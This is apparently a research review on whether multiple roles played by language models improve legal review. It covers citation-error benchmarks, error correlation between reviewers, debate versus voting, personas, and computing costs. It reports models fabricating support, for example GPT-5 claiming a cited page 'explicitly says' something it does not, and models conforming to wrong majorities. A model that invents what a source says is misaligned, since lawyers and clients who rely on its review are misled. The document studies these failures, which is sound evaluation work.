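| Model | Act in the prompt | Quotations not found in the Act | Expected sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 21.1% | 57.9% |
| Original | No | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| Trained on GRACE | Yes | 19.5% | 78.1% |
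| Trained on GRACE | No | 83.2% | 16.5% |

Supplying the Act raised the trained model's share of expected sections by about 62 points. Training raised the share by 20 points with the Act and by 7 without it. Withholding the Act is an especially hard test for the trained model, which always had the text during training, but the original model also failed without it. The expected sections come from another model's answers, and a planned review by a Canadian legal expert was unfinished, so the scores do not establish that the legal conclusions were right.

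Without the Act, the trained model wrote fluent legal prose and quoted provisions more often than the original model did, but most of the quotations were untraceable. Training on more than 1,500 legal examples did not supply the missing statute, so telling the model that it is a lawyer is unlikely to supply it either.

Even with the Act in the prompt, about one quotation in five could not be traced to it, so a software check is still worthwhile. The check has to allow for how lawyers quote, because models often joined the opening words of a section to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Xu and colleagues' software accepted such combinations and traced 80.2% of the trained model's quotations, but only 68.9% matched the Act word for word. A checker that required exact matches would have wrongly rejected most of the quotations that account for the difference.

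Steging and colleagues instead varied the roles and gave every system the same question and any accompanying legal text. Besides the plaintiff, defendant and judge, they tested a design closer to review. One instance of GPT-5-mini answered a yes-or-no question, and a second criticised the answer from four perspectives: questioning its assumptions, rebutting its arguments, offering other readings and looking for fallacies. The first instance then replied, and the exchange could continue for up to three rounds.

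When this design and a single model gave different answers, the design was right 42.6% of the time. The critics therefore seem to have made somewhat more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, although some of the disagreements must be ordinary variation between runs. The plaintiff, defendant and judge roles were right in 47.0% of their disagreements with the single model.

In the published example where roles helped, the difficulty was interpreting a clause. A privacy policy said an app collected any information showing a device's location, and the question was whether this covered WiFi location data. The single model answered no because the clause did not mention WiFi. The critics and the courtroom roles both led to the correct answer, that the broader wording includes it. Every system had the full clause, so looking up the text could not have settled the question. Steging and colleagues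 suggest, from reading a sample of answers, that several roles help most with ambiguous clauses like this one, but they did not test ambiguous and clear clauses separately.

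## How many known legal errors a model reviewer finds

Most of the experiments with roles scored a final answer, which doesn't show how many errors a reviewer noticed. Other researchers have given a model legal text with known errors and counted how many it flagged. As in role-based review, the model reviewed finished text, but none of these tests had it play several roles.

### False citations in court briefs

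Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough that AI is unlikely to have written them. The team planted false citations in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' summaries of what a case decided. The team checked these by hand and found that 258 were wrong. In total, 1,107 of the test's 4,499 citations contain an error.

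The checker is a single model that lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in the text and marks each one as correct, false or pending. It has at most 30 steps. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, or searching an opinion for a quoted phrase, and then updates the list. In one excerpt, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its citation in the database, so it searched the web, found a court document that cites the same case, and rightly accepted the citation.

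Each model also reviewed the texts without tools, under much the same instructions. With the tools, GPT-5's recall rose from 58.2% to 84.4% and its precision from 36.9% to 40.8%. Recall rose for all five models, but the overall F1 score fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B because they raised more false alarms. Weaker models tended to treat a case's absence from the CourtListener database as proof that it was invented. Of 132 genuine citations missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

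Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had access to the same database and the web. The table shows the percentage of each type of error that the two strongest systems found.

| Type of error | What is wrong | GPT-5 with tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | 100.0 | 93.5 |
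| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the text | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misdescribed content | The case does not support the claim | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Liu and colleagues call misdescribed content the hardest type of error, although five of their six systems found even fewer of the wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers are hard to catch partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. Misdescribed content is hard to catch even with a perfect copy, because the reviewer has to find the relevant passage in a long opinion, work out what the court decided and compare that with the claim. One planted error changed a statement that certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory dismissal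 into one about all private policies under Kansas law. Much of the wording still matches the opinion, but the new statement is far too broad.

In 36.7% of the misses, GPT-5 ran out of steps before it had verified the citation. In another 30.6%, it made a procedural mistake, such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format.

The perfect scores for finding non-existent citations may overstate how well the checker works. The planted citations refer to law report series that do not exist, while a model drafting a brief is more likely to invent a plausible reference to a real series. The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000. But the checker also found more than ten slips that the briefs' human authors had missed, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

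### Precision and recall in a brief with 20 citations

Suppose a brief has 20 citations, two of them false. A cautious reviewer objects to five, including both false ones. Its recall is 2/2, or 100%, and its precision is 2/5, or 40%. A more selective reviewer objects to only one of the false citations and nothing else, so its recall is 50% and its precision is 100%.

The cautious reviewer has an F1 score of 57%. The selective reviewer scores 67%, even though it leaves a false citation in the brief that could expose the lawyer to sanctions. GPT-5 and Claude Code differ in much the same way, so the better F1 score does not show which one a law firm should use.

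Precision also depends on the share of citations that are false. About a quarter are false in the benchmark, compared with a tenth in this brief. If GPT-5 found errors and objected to sound citations at the same rates as in the benchmark, it would catch 1.7 of the two false citations on average and raise about seven false alarms. Its precision would fall from 41% to about 19%. Claude Code would catch 1.3 and raise about one false alarm. These estimates assume that every false alarm concerns a different citation, so the true numbers could be lower.

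### The right case but the wrong page

Verma found that the reviewer accepted many bad citations even when it had the source. Each of 14 model configurations received a paragraph from a court opinion or brief and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the paragraph. If the citation had no page number, the model received the whole cited document.

The models flagged 93–100% of the false citations when Verma substituted an unrelated case, and 74–93% when the substitute was another case cited in the same document. When Verma changed only the page, the models flagged 37–61% of the false citations in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

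The models often accepted a wrong page if it was on the right topic. One paragraph quotes a rule that courts must analyse statements in context and cites page 364 of a case about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something about context that does not appear on that page. It invented an explanation like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed.

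This matters for role-based review because a synthesising judge role that reads only the lawyer role's comment would have no reason to doubt it. Software could catch many of these mistakes by searching the page for quoted words. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page for a paragraph that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash then found 77.9% of the wrong pages instead of 59.2%, but its false alarm rate rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall rather than better at telling wrong pages from right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception, since its detection rate rose by 15 points and its false alarm rate by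 only one. Telling a model to play a suspicious investigator could have a similar effect, so a test that reported only the extra errors found could overstate the role's benefit.

Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.4's detection rate on court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly lowered its false alarm rate. Some of the remaining misses may be sound citations, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

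### Claims that the source does not address

A reviewer must also notice when a source does not address a point. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this with 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers add in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that ...)". For each claim, seven models read the full decision and judged whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The table gives the models' average accuracy on each type of false claim.

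| How the claim is false | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It changes a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Contradicted | 97% |
| It reverses the outcome | Contradicted | 96% |
| It swaps a name or statute for another in the decision | Contradicted | 91% |
| It confuses the majority's view with a dissent | Contradicted | 86% |
| It adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | Not addressed | 81% |
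| It says the court declined to consider an argument that the decision never discusses | Not addressed | 80% |
| It adds a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | Not addressed | 72% |

The result for changed conditions is encouraging for legal review because a missed exception is often the same mistake. In the toy contract, a draft stating that the supplier can leave at any time on 30 days' notice contradicts the second half of clause 9. A reviewer given the clause should have a good chance of detecting the contradiction.

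The models accepted 15.4% of the unaddressed claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. They wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported claims. Results differed widely between models. Llama 3.3 accepted 48.8% of the unaddressed claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7%. Without Llama, the average detection rate for added precedents would be about 83%, almost the same as for undiscussed arguments, so which type ranks as hardest depends heavily on one weak model.

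Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall accuracy, 97%, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have given it an advantage. Demir and Canbaz do not report having lawyers check the labels, and some labels are debatable. For example, one decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law without describing the offence, and the claim describes it as leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. Models often accepted the claim, which counts as an error in the benchmark because the description does not appear in the decision. Demir and Canbaz acknowledge that the description is legally accurate, so a lawyer might accept it too. The models relied on legal information from their training instead of the source, which is harmless here but dangerous when that information is wrong.

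Only eight of the 3,396 claims misled all seven models. Demir and Canbaz therefore suggest having several models check each claim, but their result concerns different models, not one model in several roles.

### Errors in legal reasoning

Checking citations covers only part of a legal analysis. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* reports an older test, from February 2025, in which GPT-4o looked for errors in whole chains of reasoning. Four other models had written these chains to answer multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure.

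Four checkers, all using GPT-4o, read each chain. One looked for any error, one for misinterpretations, one for irrelevant steps and one for invented facts. The checker for invented facts wrote questions about each step and answered them from the legal text supplied with the original question. Another GPT-4o call combined the four reports. The design somewhat resembles a panel, but the checkers had different tasks rather than different professions. The paper gives no detection rate for a single general checker, so the benefit of dividing the work is unknown.

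The evaluator flagged 115 of the 132 steps that human annotators had marked as faulty and 44 of the 405 they had marked as sound, so about 72% of its flags were correct. Depending on which model wrote the steps, it flagged 84–91% of the faulty ones and accepted 86–94% of the sound ones.

These figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary review, because the evaluator could see an expert's answer to each question, while a reviewer of a new legal opinion has no such answer to compare it with. One question was where Marla is legally domiciled after she moves from Montana to Denver for a two-year course with no definite plans to leave. The expert explained that her open-ended stay makes Colorado her domicile. One model's answer described her intentions as ambiguous, and the evaluator, with the expert's explanation available, marked that step as a misinterpretation.

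The choice of base model made a large difference. With the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash found 78.1% of the faulty steps in one model's chains but recognised only 20.6% of the sound steps as sound. It would have given a synthesising judge about 32 real errors mixed with 75 false alarms. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) found a similar contrast in a much smaller test, with 16 errors planted in legal exam questions and answer options. One model judge rated all 16 as serious, while another rated only three that way.

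A model reviewer can also agree with human labels yet disagree with people about where an analysis is weak. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, model judges marked down the third step of the reasoning in two of the settings, while human annotators found the more serious inconsistencies in the fourth step.

Models are also better at finding errors than at correcting them. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tested both on faulty court judgments, and every model did substantially worse at correction. In the civil procedure test, two models scored lower when they reviewed and revised their own answers than when they only reasoned step by step. Llama-3-8B fell from 53.7% to 48.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 63.3% to 61.5%. Adding descriptions of common errors to the prompt raised Llama's score after revision to 52.6% but lowered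 Gemini's to 59.8%.

### What these tests imply for a panel of roles

A role without access to the cited source cannot confirm that the source says what the draft claims, but it can still raise useful suspicions. Without tools, GPT-5 flagged more than half of the false citations, though 63% of its flags were wrong.

A reviewer needs different sources to find different errors. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test built from contracts with planted contradictions, separates clauses that conflict with another part of the same contract from clauses that conflict with outside law. A role given only the contract could find the first kind, but it would also need the statute to find the second.

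Verma's results show that a model given the source can still invent support that the source does not contain. This strengthens the case for having software check each role's quotations, as LabourCrew does. The citation benchmarks would also be suitable for comparing a panel with a plain reviewer that has the same tools and number of model calls, but none of these studies made that comparison.

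## Whether roles played by one model give independent scrutiny

Suppose three reviewers read the same draft and each misses 40% of its errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss 6.4% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same errors, the panel misses 40%, no better than one reviewer. If they behave like a single reviewer half the time and independently the other half, the panel misses 23.2%.

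Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the correct passages, at least one of three independent reviewers will object to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of them, while three who always agree will object to 10%. Independent reviewers therefore find more real errors for the synthesising judge to act on, but also raise more bad objections for it to reject.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two reviewers. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

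*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for two equally accurate reviewers who always fail together. Behaving like a single reviewer half the time gives a correlation of 0.5. With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often everyone fails at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, so a tester has to count those cases directly.

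### Two reasons why roles agree

Conformity and shared error can both make roles agree, but they need different remedies. In conformity, a role adopts a view only because another role stated it, which requires the roles to read each other's comments. Shared error can occur even when the roles work separately, because they have the same base model or lack the same information. The copied misreading of Article 136(2) in L-MAD looks like conformity, while the questions that every setup got wrong suggest shared error.

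| Remedy | Effect on conformity | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate first opinions | Strong, because a role cannot copy a comment it has not read | None |
| Hidden identities | Partial: removes deference to a title, but not to a majority | None |
| Voting | Strong if the roles vote before reading each other | Corrects occasional slips, but a mistake that most roles make wins the vote |
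| Different base models | Weak, because one model can copy another | Partial, because different models still make many of the same mistakes |
| Outside sources | Partial: gives a role grounds to hold its position | Strong if information was missing, weaker if the roles misread it |

### What happens when models read each other's answers

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested debate on logic puzzles, where every answer is provably right or wrong. Each player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. A team of models had to work out each player's type from the players' statements about each other. Each model first proposed a complete answer separately. The models then discussed one player at a time, revised their answers after each discussion, and finally voted on every player.

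Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents could see each other's stated confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, and the puzzle's size. The standard team had three different models.

The team's majority answer was completely right in 17.3% of four-player puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. In eight-player puzzles, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. But the models first tried to solve for all the players at once, and the debate then made each model work through the puzzle one player at a time. Wu and colleagues did not test models that went through the same steps alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

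Wu and colleagues report how often agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, in only 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. The study does not give an overall rate at which majorities overrode a correct minority. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correction rates to majority pressure. However, an agent in a wrong majority had already made the mistake alone, so the figures reflect both conformity and errors the agents shared.

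The accuracy of a team's first answers best predicted its final accuracy. A team that started 10 percentage points higher finished about 6 points higher, other things being equal. Teams also did better when they began without a clear majority. Larger teams did better too, but the fourth agent added to the standard team was the strongest available, so the gain may come from its ability rather than the team's size. The order of discussion, visible confidence and a second pass had no significant effect.

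Mixing strong models brought modest further gains over three copies of one strong model. With three copies of a weak model, changing the order, the number of passes or whether confidence was visible made almost no difference.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven sets, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the best of nine debate designs for each model.

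| Model | Single answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over debate comes entirely from the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six sets. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points when the arithmetic questions were excluded. Debate therefore added little or nothing to a vote in this experiment, although it was not always as harmful as the overall averages suggest.

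Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent treats the others' answers as evidence and becomes more confident in an answer each time another agent gives it. This resembles drawing a ball from an urn, then returning it with another ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with three white balls and two black ones, the share of white balls may drift up or down, but its expected value stays at 60%. Such a sequence is called a martingale. In the same way, a debate may make the agents confident in a right or wrong answer, but it doesn't improve the average agent's chance of being right.

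The proof assumes that agents count answers and give no extra weight to good arguments. It therefore describes pure conformity and doesn't rule out that a sound objection could persuade the others. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy barely changed between rounds, as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, improved sharply on puzzles where they could check each claim against the other statements, much as a reviewer can check the text of a contract for a missed exception.

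Both experiments concern debate over an answer, so neither measures how many errors reviewers would find in a finished draft.

### Roles change what a model emphasises

Roles affect how a model presents a legal text. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models summarised the criminal cases as a judge, prosecutor or defence attorney, or with no role. In private-law cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and defence attorney.

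Summaries written as an attorney for one side generally included fewer of the court's facts than those written as a judge or with no role. Three people with Swiss legal training saw the same pattern in ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The three agreed only moderately with each other about criminal cases and less about private ones.

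The effect was weaker in the automatic scores. Cho and colleagues scored each summary by the share of favourable facts it included minus the share of unfavourable ones. With GPT-4o as the grader, defence summaries scored 0.012 in favour of the defence, prosecutor summaries 0.001 and summaries with no role 0.047. The clearer differences that people saw may therefore have come as much from wording and argument as from the choice of facts. Each attorney's instructions to support the client and rebut counterarguments may also have mattered more than the job title.

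Roles that emphasise different points can still make the same errors. Suppose a prosecutor role stresses the fingerprints in a theft case and a defence role stresses the alibi. If the base model wrongly gives the maximum sentence as five years, both roles may repeat that figure. Comparing their summaries would not reveal the mistake, even though they would read like the work of two people with opposing interests. Varied comments are also weak evidence that the roles detect errors, because two people can hold different opinions without either being wrong.

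*More Is Not More* (2026) reports that personas substantially widened the range of opinions from all seven models tested. When 20 personas were split into four groups, 59–82% of the opinion categories in each group appeared in no other group. Adding personas widened the range more than writing longer descriptions of each one. This variety could help a designer gather a broad set of public concerns about a policy, but it is less useful for finding the date a contract ends, which has one right answer.

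Emphasis could still improve detection by directing the roles to different parts of a document. If the investigator checks a payment date that the lawyer ignores, the panel may find an error that the lawyer alone would miss. But the omissions in Cho and colleagues' attorney summaries suggest that a reviewer who concentrates on one side's facts may overlook errors in the rest. Testing whether different roles improve coverage would require comparing the combined coverage of three differently assigned readers with that of three plain readers. Cho and colleagues didn't make this comparison because they measured each summary separately.

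### How often one model's roles fail together

The closest direct measurement is in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), where GPT-5.5 Chat played three roles. The sceptic looked for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and completeness. Each role read a claim with its evidence and decided separately whether the evidence supported it. The roles then read each other's arguments and could revise their opinions. They were reviewing finished statements, but these came from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rather than legal drafts.

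Ji measured the correlation between the roles' errors on six sets of claims.

| Pair of roles | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | All sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic and advocate | 0.288 | 0.983 | 0.516 |
| Sceptic and domain expert | 0.405 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.671 | 0.927 | 0.858 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes:

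*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of reviewers and *r* their average correlation. Applied to Ji's combined figures, it gives about 1.3 independent votes from three roles. On individual sets, the result ranges from 1.1 to 1.4. Ji does not specify whether the correlations use verdicts from before or after the roles read each other, so some of the overlap may be conformity.

The sceptic was the most useful source of variety, particularly on the dataset with the lowest correlation, which tested whether passages supported claims from Wikipedia. But any two roles could outvote the third, and the advocate and the domain expert usually failed on the same items. A synthesising judge could still have acted on the sceptic's reasons.

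False alarms were a serious problem. In one test, each item combined four claims and counted as supported only if all four were, much as a paragraph of legal advice may depend on several statements. The panel recognised only 3.8% of the fully supported items as supported. The correlation of 0.983 between sceptic and advocate comes from this set, where the roles rarely accepted anything.

Better role descriptions did not solve the problem. Ji tested seven rewrites of the prompts on 120 new items, and 49 items stayed wrong under the original and every rewrite. Forty of those were supported claims that the panel rejected. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but all seven newly correct answers replaced abstentions, so it mainly made the panel abstain less often. Hiding which role had written each argument changed accuracy by at most one or two points on the three sets where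 Ji tried it. Ji also compared the panel with a single judge, but the judge used a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the roles.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared one model with and without roles, giving each method the same evidence for 300 public claims. In the role-based system, an advocate quoted evidence about the claim, and a challenger looked for counter-evidence without reading the advocate's reply. Software checked that the quotations existed. An auditor then decided what each quotation showed, without knowing what the other roles had said it proved. Software turned the auditor's findings into a verdict or an abstention.

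With the 9B version of Qwen 3.5 in every role, the results were as follows.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 186 |
| Vote over five answers from that judge | 196 |
| Roles alone | 164 |
| One judge, overruled whenever the roles reached a verdict | 195 |

The vote and the combination of judge and roles processed similar amounts of text and were almost equally accurate. The roles alone did worse, mainly because they abstained on 132 claims. When the roles overruled the judge, they corrected 16 mistakes and introduced seven. The panel also made many of the judge's mistakes. The overlap in their errors was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the errors fall on the same claims.

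Roles played by one model can share an error even when they are prompted separately. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence relevant to the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage said that a different statement came from "a prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted this passage as refuting the claim. The auditor, played by the same model, agreed, although it could not see their interpretation. The software also accepted the quotation because it was genuine. A larger Qwen model in the auditor's role rejected the passage.

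### Whether expert personas improve accuracy

A role can also change a reviewer's own accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models with personas such as mathematician, programmer and critic. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In another test, a model graded written answers out of ten, and the results are harder to interpret. Personas lowered scores for coding by 0.65 points but raised scores for extracting information by the same amount.

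None of the personas was a lawyer, and the models were mostly small. Still, the pattern suggests keeping role descriptions short. A lawyer role may help a model pull the relevant terms out of a contract but worsen its recall of the law. Hu and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

Other results are more favourable to personas. Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with five personas instead of five identical agents. On medical questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist raised the vote's accuracy from 79.4% to 82.4% (from 216 to 224 correct answers out of 272). Debate among these personas reached 84.2%. On school mathematics, where the panel included a lawyer, personas lowered the average agent's accuracy from 87.1% to 80.5%, but the vote's accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.7%. The agents apparently made more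 mistakes, but the mistakes differed enough for the vote to correct them.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) found a similar trade-off in judgements about which stories resemble each other. Personas with more distinct perspectives were individually less accurate than another set, but their errors were less correlated (0.388 versus 0.461). After voting, the more distinct set scored 75.3% and the other 76.0%, so the distinct perspectives made up for most of the lost accuracy but did not produce a better panel.

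### Whether mixing base models helps more

Different base models should share fewer mistakes than one model playing several roles, and some measurements support this. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, mixed panels of two to four models scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher than panels of the same size that resampled one model of similar individual accuracy. However, the contest has only 30 problems, and agreement within a mixed panel was a less reliable sign of a correct answer than agreement within a single-model panel.

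Using any different model accounted for most of the fall in correlation, and choosing one from another family reduced it only a little further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although no public information links them. A firm that chooses the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

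Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The predicted figure for the majority was 94% if the models had erred independently. On two related tests, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

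The nine models, which came from seven families, all agreed on 319 items and were still wrong on 29 of them (9%). Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and chose items on which people often disagreed. A user also needs labelled examples to find out which single model is best.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models missed may have inflated that figure. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5% but well above the average model's 74.6%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a synthesising judge able to recognise the right answer could have scored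 higher than the vote, but the study did not test one. The models had no sources to consult, and all received the same role, an expert in Colombian law.

The formula at the start of this section helps explain why mixing models can reduce shared errors only slightly, or not at all. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity rather than from its written answer. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

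If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the share of errors both miss from 24.6% to 22.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each reviewer so that it misses 30% would lower that share to 16.6%. Replacing the second copy of a strong model with a weaker model from another company may therefore let more errors through.

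Pavlíček and colleagues found no advantage in replacing the auditor in a panel of 27B Qwen models with a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4 31B. Among the claims that the single 27B Qwen judge had got wrong, the panel's verdicts were wrong in 32 of 59 cases with Gemma as auditor and 24 of 52 with Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance. When each model judged alone, both were wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both often answered that the evidence was insufficient when the human fact-checkers considered it adequate. For example, both gave this answer to a claim that two named men had received eight-month sentences, because the passage describing the sentences did not name them.

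The smaller 9B Qwen model gave definite verdicts more often, and its errors overlapped less with those of the 27B model than Gemma's did. Using it as the auditor raised the 27B judge from 156 correct verdicts to 186, the largest improvement in the study, but the 9B model also scored 186 when it answered alone.

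## What the extra review costs in computing and lawyers' time

An answer without review takes one call to a model. Three roles and a judge add four calls for every issue they review, and a debate takes one call per agent in each round plus at least one for the decision. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price, because providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge for both the text a model reads and the text it writes, and the model has to read its material from the beginning on each new call.

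### Reviewing a memo with ten issues

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token memo on ten issues, using a 20,000-token file containing a contract and the relevant statutes. Each reviewer reads the file and the memo and writes 500 tokens on each issue. The judge reads the same material plus the reviewers' comments, and also writes 500 tokens on each issue. In the debate, three agents argue each issue for three rounds and reread all the messages from earlier rounds. These lengths are invented, and the totals leave out the short instructions in each prompt.

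Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's current price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Rereading text that the provider has stored from an earlier call (cached text) costs $0.20 per million tokens. The last column assumes that every call after the first reads the file and the memo from the cache, and excludes any storage charge.

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Cost with caching |
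|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the memo | 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | $0.36 | – |
| One plain reviewer, all issues at once | 1 | 25,000 | 5,000 | $0.40 | – |
| Three roles and a judge, all issues at once | 4 | 115,000 | 20,000 | $1.72 | $1.14 |
| Three roles and a judge, issue by issue | 40 | 1,015,000 | 20,000 | $8.92 | $1.32 |
| Debate and a decision, issue by issue | 100 | 2,680,000 | 50,000 | $23.44 | $4.14 |

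Reviewing the memo issue by issue costs about 25 times as much as writing it. Roughly nine-tenths of that cost comes from reading the same 25,000 tokens 40 times, so caching saves a lot. With caching, the source file accounts for about 32 cents of the bill, so price is a poor reason to withhold the contract or the statutes from the roles.

Assigning roles adds almost nothing to the cost of the review. Forty calls to a reviewer with no assigned profession would cost $8.80, so the choice between that reviewer and the panel depends on which finds more errors.

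The actual cost would be somewhat higher. The table excludes the calls that identify the issues, and a final call to rewrite the memo would add about 44 cents. Models that reason at length before answering also produce much more text. If each of the 40 calls produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, the panel would cost another $4.80.

These sums are small compared with a lawyer's pay. At $300 an hour, the panel's total bill of $8.92 would cover less than two minutes of a lawyer's time. A false alarm that takes the lawyer ten minutes to dismiss costs $50, more than five times that bill.

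### What extra tokens bought in D3

Computing costs matter more when a system has to make thousands of judgements. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, a paper they have since revised, measured the accuracy and token use of a courtroom-style system that grades chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played every role. The system picked the better of two answers to a general question, and the researchers counted how often its choice matched people's. The test therefore covered a judge's choice between arguments, not legal analysis or the review of a finished draft.

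D3 has two protocols. In the parallel one, three advocates for each answer write separate defences, which the system merges into one per side. A judge scores the two sides once. Five jurors with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker then read the whole record and vote. This takes at least 12 model calls: six for the advocates, one for the judge and five for the jurors.

In the multi-round protocol, each answer has one advocate. The judge scores both arguments and gives feedback, and the advocates revise in the next round. The debate stops when the scores settle or it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens, and then the jurors vote. Debates averaged 2.71 rounds out of a possible five, which works out to about 13 model calls.

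The table gives the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. ChatEval is an earlier system in which several personas debate.

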